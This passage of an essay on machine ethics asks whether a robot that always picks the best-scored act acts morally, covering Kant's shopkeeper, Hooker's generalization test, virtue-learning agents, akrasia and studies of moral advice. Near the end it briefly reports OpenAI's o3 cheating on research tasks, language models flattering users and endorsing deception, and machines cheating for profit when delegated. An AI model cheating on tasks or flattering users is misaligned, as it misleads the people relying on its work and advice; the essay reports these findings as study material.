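Suppose that in every situation the pill robot meets, the action with the highest score is the one it ought to take, and the robot takes it. Some philosophers and engineers would say this is all anyone could ask of it. Others would say the robot still doesn't act morally, because acting morally also depends on why one acts.

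### Judging by acts

In *Moral Mechanisms*, Davenport (2014) suggests that we ask whether each of an agent's acts is moral instead of whether the agent is. He thinks of morals as the norms that let a group's members live together and do well. An act is moral if it fits those norms, whoever performs it. He is willing to count sheepdogs and robots as members if they play their part.

He also argues from computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. If people make moral decisions by computing, then a system made of some other material could make them too by doing equivalent computations. This argument covers only machines that work much as we do, so it doesn't apply to the pill robot, which adds two numbers.

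Some philosophers require a moral agent to intend the good. Davenport replies that we reward rescue dogs without settling what they intend, and that since we can never fully know another mind, "all that matters is the resulting interaction". Yet he also defines a moral agent as one that considers how its actions will affect others, which depends on what happens inside the agent. He would give agents the benefit of the doubt because we usually can't observe this. That is fair for dogs and strangers, but we don't need to do it for the Andersons' eldercare robot, because anyone can open its table of scores and see what it takes into account.

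His two standards, norms and well-being, can also conflict. He mentions Alan Turing, whom a British court convicted for homosexual acts that broke the norms of the time but harmed nobody. He adds that societies need misfits who push them to include more people. If fitting the norms made an act moral, the suffragettes would have acted immorally until they won. Well-being therefore has to be the more basic standard, which brings his view close to the consequentialist form of claim A.

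Builders of moral machines often focus on behaviour for practical reasons, as the Andersons do. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) say we can call a machine moral for all practical purposes if people can't tell its moral behaviour from a person's. They leave open whether the machine would truly be moral or only simulate morality.

### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does it because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant said that the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty has no moral worth.

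The shopkeeper's motive matters for two reasons. First, he is honest only while it is profitable, so he may cheat a tourist who will never come back. Second, even if honesty is always profitable, something seems to be missing, because his customers' claim to fair treatment plays no part in his decision. A robot that picks the right action in every situation would not cheat the tourist, but her claim to fair treatment may still play no part in its decision.

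A cash machine that pays out the correct amount is a mechanical version of the shopkeeper. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan explain that the philosopher James Moor called it an "implicit ethical agent" because it behaves in a way that is consistent with honesty without representing honesty. An "explicit" ethical agent represents ethical considerations and acts on them, so Moor thought it could act from ethics. A "full" ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and mental states that are about things. Formosa and Ryan count even a simple car as an explicit agent if it swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians because that maximises happiness.

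By this standard the pill robot is an explicit agent too. But the shopkeeper can also represent honesty, since he knows which prices are fair. His fault is that he cares about them only for the sake of profit. The robot isn't quite like him, since it doesn't seek profit. It isn't like an honest person either, because it would follow a column of scores for cruelty just as readily if given one.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) apply Kant's point to weapons that choose their own targets. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but cannot appreciate why anybody's death matters. Many of us would be uneasy about sending him to war. They think an autonomous weapon is in the same position, because it has no beliefs about what counts as a reason for killing.

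Part of this unease probably comes from doubt that the soldier will keep to the rules. If we were certain that he would, it would be harder to say what is wrong with sending him. Those who make the argument also accept that it has an odd result for landmines. A mine that recognised and spared civilians would be choosing its victims without the right reasons, so the objection would apply to it but not to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They add that sparing civilians would still be an improvement, and that their objection can give way if machines make far fewer mistakes than soldiers. People living near the minefield would surely care more about the improvement than about the objection.

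Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies" because a being that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot understand what is wrong with causing pain, and so cannot be accountable for causing it. Davenport discusses people who are born unable to feel pain and survive childhood only because their families watch them closely. He concludes that any agent needs some signal that serves the function of pain, though not necessarily a biological one. This shows how a machine could protect itself, but it doesn't show how a machine could understand somebody else's suffering. People who cannot feel pain do count against a narrow version of Véliz's claim, since they can presumably learn that it is wrong to hurt others. She could answer that they have felt other kinds of distress.

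In the same year, Robert Sparrow gave a different argument, that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person and the force of a moral remark depends partly on the speaker's life. A widow can tell a grieving friend things that would mean little coming from a machine. This seems right about moral advice, but it matters less for a robot that only has to decide when to repeat a reminder.

Engineers can answer all these critics by saying that their aim is safety, which requires only good conduct. A patient who gets the right pill at the right time is no worse off because the robot felt nothing. That is true, but designers see a machine's conduct in only some situations. A self-interested shopkeeper's accounts look the same as an honest one's until he gets a chance to cheat unnoticed. So even an engineer with no interest in the moral worth of her machine's choices has reason to find out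 what they depend on, though she doesn't have to find out whether the machine is conscious.

### Reasons that everyone could act on

John Hooker (not the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker) thinks that a machine could act for reasons without having feelings. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), he defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only a physical explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. A household robot might explain that it left the dishes unwashed because its joints are rusting and a mechanic advised it to avoid water. Hooker says we can rationally treat the robot as an agent if it can regularly give explanations like this, even if we could have predicted everything it did from its program.

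Hooker then argues that reasons apply to anyone in the same position, so when a man decides to lie because it is convenient, he is deciding that everyone should lie when it is convenient. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies and they would achieve nothing, so the man is adopting a policy that he also has to reject. Hooker concludes that such reasons are too incoherent to explain what the man did, and that his lie is therefore not an action. In his view, a truly autonomous machine always has coherent reasons, so it would always be ethical.

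Kant's test is more flexible than his reputation suggests. Someone who lies to hide a refugee passes it, because if everyone in that position lied, the authorities might stop believing them but still wouldn't learn where the refugee was.

Even so, a liar's reasons do seem to explain his lie. If a man hides the rust on a car because he wants the money and expects the buyer to believe him, we understand why he did it, even though his reasons don't justify it. The conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if only ethical machines count as autonomous, an engineer who has built a clever machine still has to find out whether it is autonomous in this sense.

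Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) turn the idea into a procedure in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They write a machine's plan as a conditional, "if the facts are such-and-such, do A", and use ethical principles to work out what would have to be true for the plan to be ethical. The machine can then learn from data whether those conditions hold. The principles don't come from the data, because how people behave doesn't establish how they ought to behave.

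Suppose a care robot plans to tell anxious patients that their test results look fine whenever this would calm them. To pass a generalization test, the plan must still calm patients if every care robot followed it. Researchers could ask patients whether it would.

A machine that scored each lie separately might get this case wrong. One robot's lie calms one patient and has almost no effect on anyone's trust in robots, so it may be the highest-valued action. If thousands of robots reason the same way, patients will stop believing any of them. A consequentialist designer can avoid this by scoring the policy for all the robots at once, which makes sense when they share a program. She and Hooker would then both forbid the lie, she because patients lose something valuable and he because the reasons for lying contradict themselves.

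### Building character instead of scoring acts

Aristotle thought that good conduct comes from good character, which people acquire through practice and by following the example of those who have it. Some researchers want to build machines that would similarly develop stable dispositions, such as honesty and courage, and act from them without scoring every action.

The scoring formula applies only once somebody has described the situation and listed the actions, so it leaves out the step of noticing that a situation calls for moral thought. Berberich and Diepold give the example of a passenger on a full bus when an elderly woman gets on. Deciding to offer her a seat is easy, but the passenger first has to notice her. They suggest that a machine could learn which situations call for moral thought, as vision systems learn where people look in a picture.

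Berberich and Diepold propose teaching the machine good character by inferring a reward function from an admirable person's conduct, as in the Pac-Man program, and training the machine on it. They accept that this method depends on a value function. They say that virtue ethics includes a "value-maximizing policy", and that the main difficulty is specifying a reward for eudaimonia, the flourishing life that Aristotle thought the virtues serve.

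In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) wrote a program that learns from people it admires. It calculates an action's total utility by adding the utilities of the states the action starts and subtracting those of the states it ends, over future periods. In an invented example, a seller admits that a lamp is old. The admission starts a state in which the buyer knows what she is getting, worth 3 in each of the next two periods, and ends a state in which the seller could expect a high price, worth 1 in each. The total is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. An observer who is pleased and believes that the total is above zero admires the seller.

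Once the observer has admired someone often enough, she treats that person as an exemplar and looks for patterns to copy. If the exemplar is truthful with both Jack and Jill, the observer learns to be truthful with everyone. In a small simulated market, an agent watched a seller correctly describe one new item and one old one, then answered truthfully about another item.

The agent learned to state something if it believes the statement is true and that making it has positive utility. So the program uses a score twice, first to decide whom to admire and then as a condition for being honest. This condition would stop the agent from telling a burglar where the insulin is, but we don't usually call a man honest if he tells the truth only after checking that the utility is positive. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where the utilities should come from.

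Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, presents what he describes as the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents in moral simulations. Small neural networks represent the virtues and determine each agent's actions. After each action, feedback adjusts the networks based on whether it raised or lowered the agent's eudaimonia. He placed these agents in a simulated world where each has to balance its own interests against cooperation, and reports that they learned to handle the cooperation problems.

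Stenseke thinks exemplars alone are not enough, because people disagree about who is virtuous and it is circular to define virtues as the traits of virtuous people. Appealing to eudaimonia, or flourishing, avoids this circularity, but he says it "can functionally be viewed as the value function". Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as flourishing, just as they had to choose the values and weights in the formula. His later thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

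Using a value function in training doesn't make the approach pointless. Praise can teach a child to share, and later she may share without expecting praise or comparing the alternatives. A trained machine could also act from its dispositions, without calculating the value of each option. A consequentialist designer can welcome this, since it resembles what Railton recommends for people. But Aristotle also required a virtuous person to choose good acts for their own sake, and cooperation in a simulated world is no evidence that a machine does so.

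### Judging an act best and not doing it

People often judge that an action is best and then don't do it. A man with nothing else to do may conclude that he ought to visit his father in hospital, yet stay on the sofa. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates thought anyone who takes the worse option must believe at the time that it is better. Aristotle objected that this contradicts the plain facts, but allowed that a weak-willed person may know what is best only in the way a drunk man knows the verses he is reciting.

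In 1970 Donald Davidson set out the puzzle as three claims that each seem true but cannot easily be true together:

- If someone judges one act better than another, she wants to do it more.
- If she wants to do it more and is free to do either, she will do it if she intentionally does either of them.
- People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse.

Davidson distinguished between judging that an action is better given all one's reasons and judging simply that it is better. He thought the second kind of judgement goes with action. The man on the sofa makes only the first kind about visiting, so on this account he fails to reason properly. But a man can apparently think, without qualification, that he should get up, and still not move.

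Philosophers also disagree about the related question of whether moral judgements must motivate. Internalists say that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that this explains why a good person's motives change with her opinions. If an argument convinces her that a different party deserves her vote, she will normally want to vote for that party. Externalists reply that a separate desire to do what is right explains the change. They also point to people with severe depression, who may see clearly what they ought to do and feel no inclination to do it. Such cases seem possible, so the most plausible form of internalism applies only to people whose motivation is working normally.

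That isn't enough for claim B, because a stronger motive can override a weaker one. Scoring actions will make a person behave ethically only if she usually does what scores highest. Some accounts of value include this condition. Hooker says that part of regarding happiness as valuable is doing what one can to promote it, within the limits of morality, so someone who doesn't do this doesn't really value it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) describe values as rankings of options that motivate people's choices. They imagine an honest customer who could steal an expensive book unseen, and expect her to leave the shop without it.

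Taken strictly, these accounts imply that nobody can act against her own values, because failing to act on a value would prove that she didn't hold it. Most of us use the word "value" more loosely, and would say that a smoker can value his health.

People can also fail to live up to their values without noticing. Kim and colleagues review research on "bounded ethicality", behaviour that conflicts with a person's own moral beliefs, often because of unconscious influences. A manager who believes in equal treatment may favour applicants who resemble him without feeling tempted to do wrong. Stronger willpower would not help him, because he thinks he is already choosing the highest-scoring action.

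### What moral thinking changes in people

Ethics professors spend their careers judging acts, so studying them is one way to test whether moral judgement improves conduct. In a study published in 2013, Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. More than 80 per cent of each group said it is morally bad not to answer students' emails consistently, and most professors claimed to answer at least 95 per cent of them. The researchers then sent professors three emails that looked like queries from students. Each group answered about 60 per cent, and professors' moral opinions were not significantly related to how many emails they answered in any of the groups.

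In a 2014 paper they reported that 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, almost the same as the 38 per cent among all the professors. A large difference in opinion thus went with no clear difference in reported conduct. These figures alone don't prove that any ethicist ate meat against her own judgement, because 60 and 37 add up to less than 100, so the ethicists who disapproved and those who had eaten meat could be entirely different people.

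The email study is better evidence because it measured what people did and compared it with what they thought. But three emails are a small sample of anyone's behaviour, and spam filters may have caught some of them.

In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested what happens when someone starts to think about a moral question, which we can't learn by comparing professors. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in small groups. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students.

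| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat, after | 45% | 52% |

An ordinary class therefore seems to have cut students' meat purchases by about one in every seven or eight. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of professors, because the researchers controlled who studied what and didn't rely on students' own reports. But the receipts don't cover what students ate elsewhere, and it is unclear which part of the class made the difference. If the video disgusted some students, they may have changed their lunches without first changing their view of what is right.

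### Moral advice from machines

Someone who can't work out the value of her options could ask a language model to do it. Whether she then acts better depends on how good the advice is and whether she follows it.

Margarita Leib and colleagues tested the effects of honest and dishonest advice in an experiment published in 2024. Participants could earn more by misreporting a die roll, and some first read advice written by a person or a language model. Advice to cheat increased cheating, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. The results were similar for human and machine advice, and telling participants the source made no difference. Most people already know that lying for money is wrong, so participants may have learned nothing new from the honest advice but found an excuse in the dishonest advice.

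Later studies looked at people's own problems. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. The advice didn't produce a lasting improvement in well-being. Most of these choices were not specifically moral, and the participants reported their own behaviour, which the professors in the email study did inaccurately.

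Also in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet participants rated these answers as better. The experiments measured willingness rather than behaviour, and people who say they won't apologise may still do so later.

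Together, these studies provide some evidence that a machine's advice can affect how people act, but little evidence that it makes them behave better. The advice seems to have the most effect when it supports what they already wanted to do.

### The gap in a machine

A program that scores actions and carries out the one with the highest score can't show akrasia, or weakness of will. It may break down, but it can't score one action highest and then choose another. To make a robot akratic, an engineer would have to add a second source of behaviour that could override the scores. Bringsjord's group has represented akrasia in the formal logic that Govindarajulu and colleagues later used for honesty.

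Because of the same direct connection, a machine's conscience affects what it does, whereas a person's may not. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that agents playing text-based games behaved more ethically when they had an "artificial conscience", a model of morality that influences which actions they take. The man on the sofa also has a conscience, but he stays there even though it makes him feel guilty.

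Language models are different, because they can state a verdict without using it to choose what to do. OpenAI's o3, for example, cheated on research tasks even though it could say that users didn't want this. This differs from weakness of will, though it looks similar from outside, because the man on the sofa feels at least some pull towards the hospital. A model's answer to a moral question may have no influence on how it performs a task, so training can improve the answer without changing the model's behaviour.

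A machine's actions can also fail to reflect the values of the person it acts for. Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in 2025 in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they instead chose how far a machine should aim for accuracy or for profit, more than 80 per cent cheated to some degree. They could ask for profit without lying or telling the machine to lie. Reluctance to state a false number had apparently kept many people honest, but nothing similar constrained the machine.

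People may sometimes act better by failing to do what they think is right. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He sets out to do it, finds that he can't, and blames himself for being weak. Nomy Arpaly has argued that Huck acts for the right reasons, even though he thinks he is doing wrong, because he responds to Jim as a person. A machine would act better without Huck's kind of weakness if its scores were right, but one that scored actions by the values Huck had learned, and always chose the highest, would have turned Jim in.
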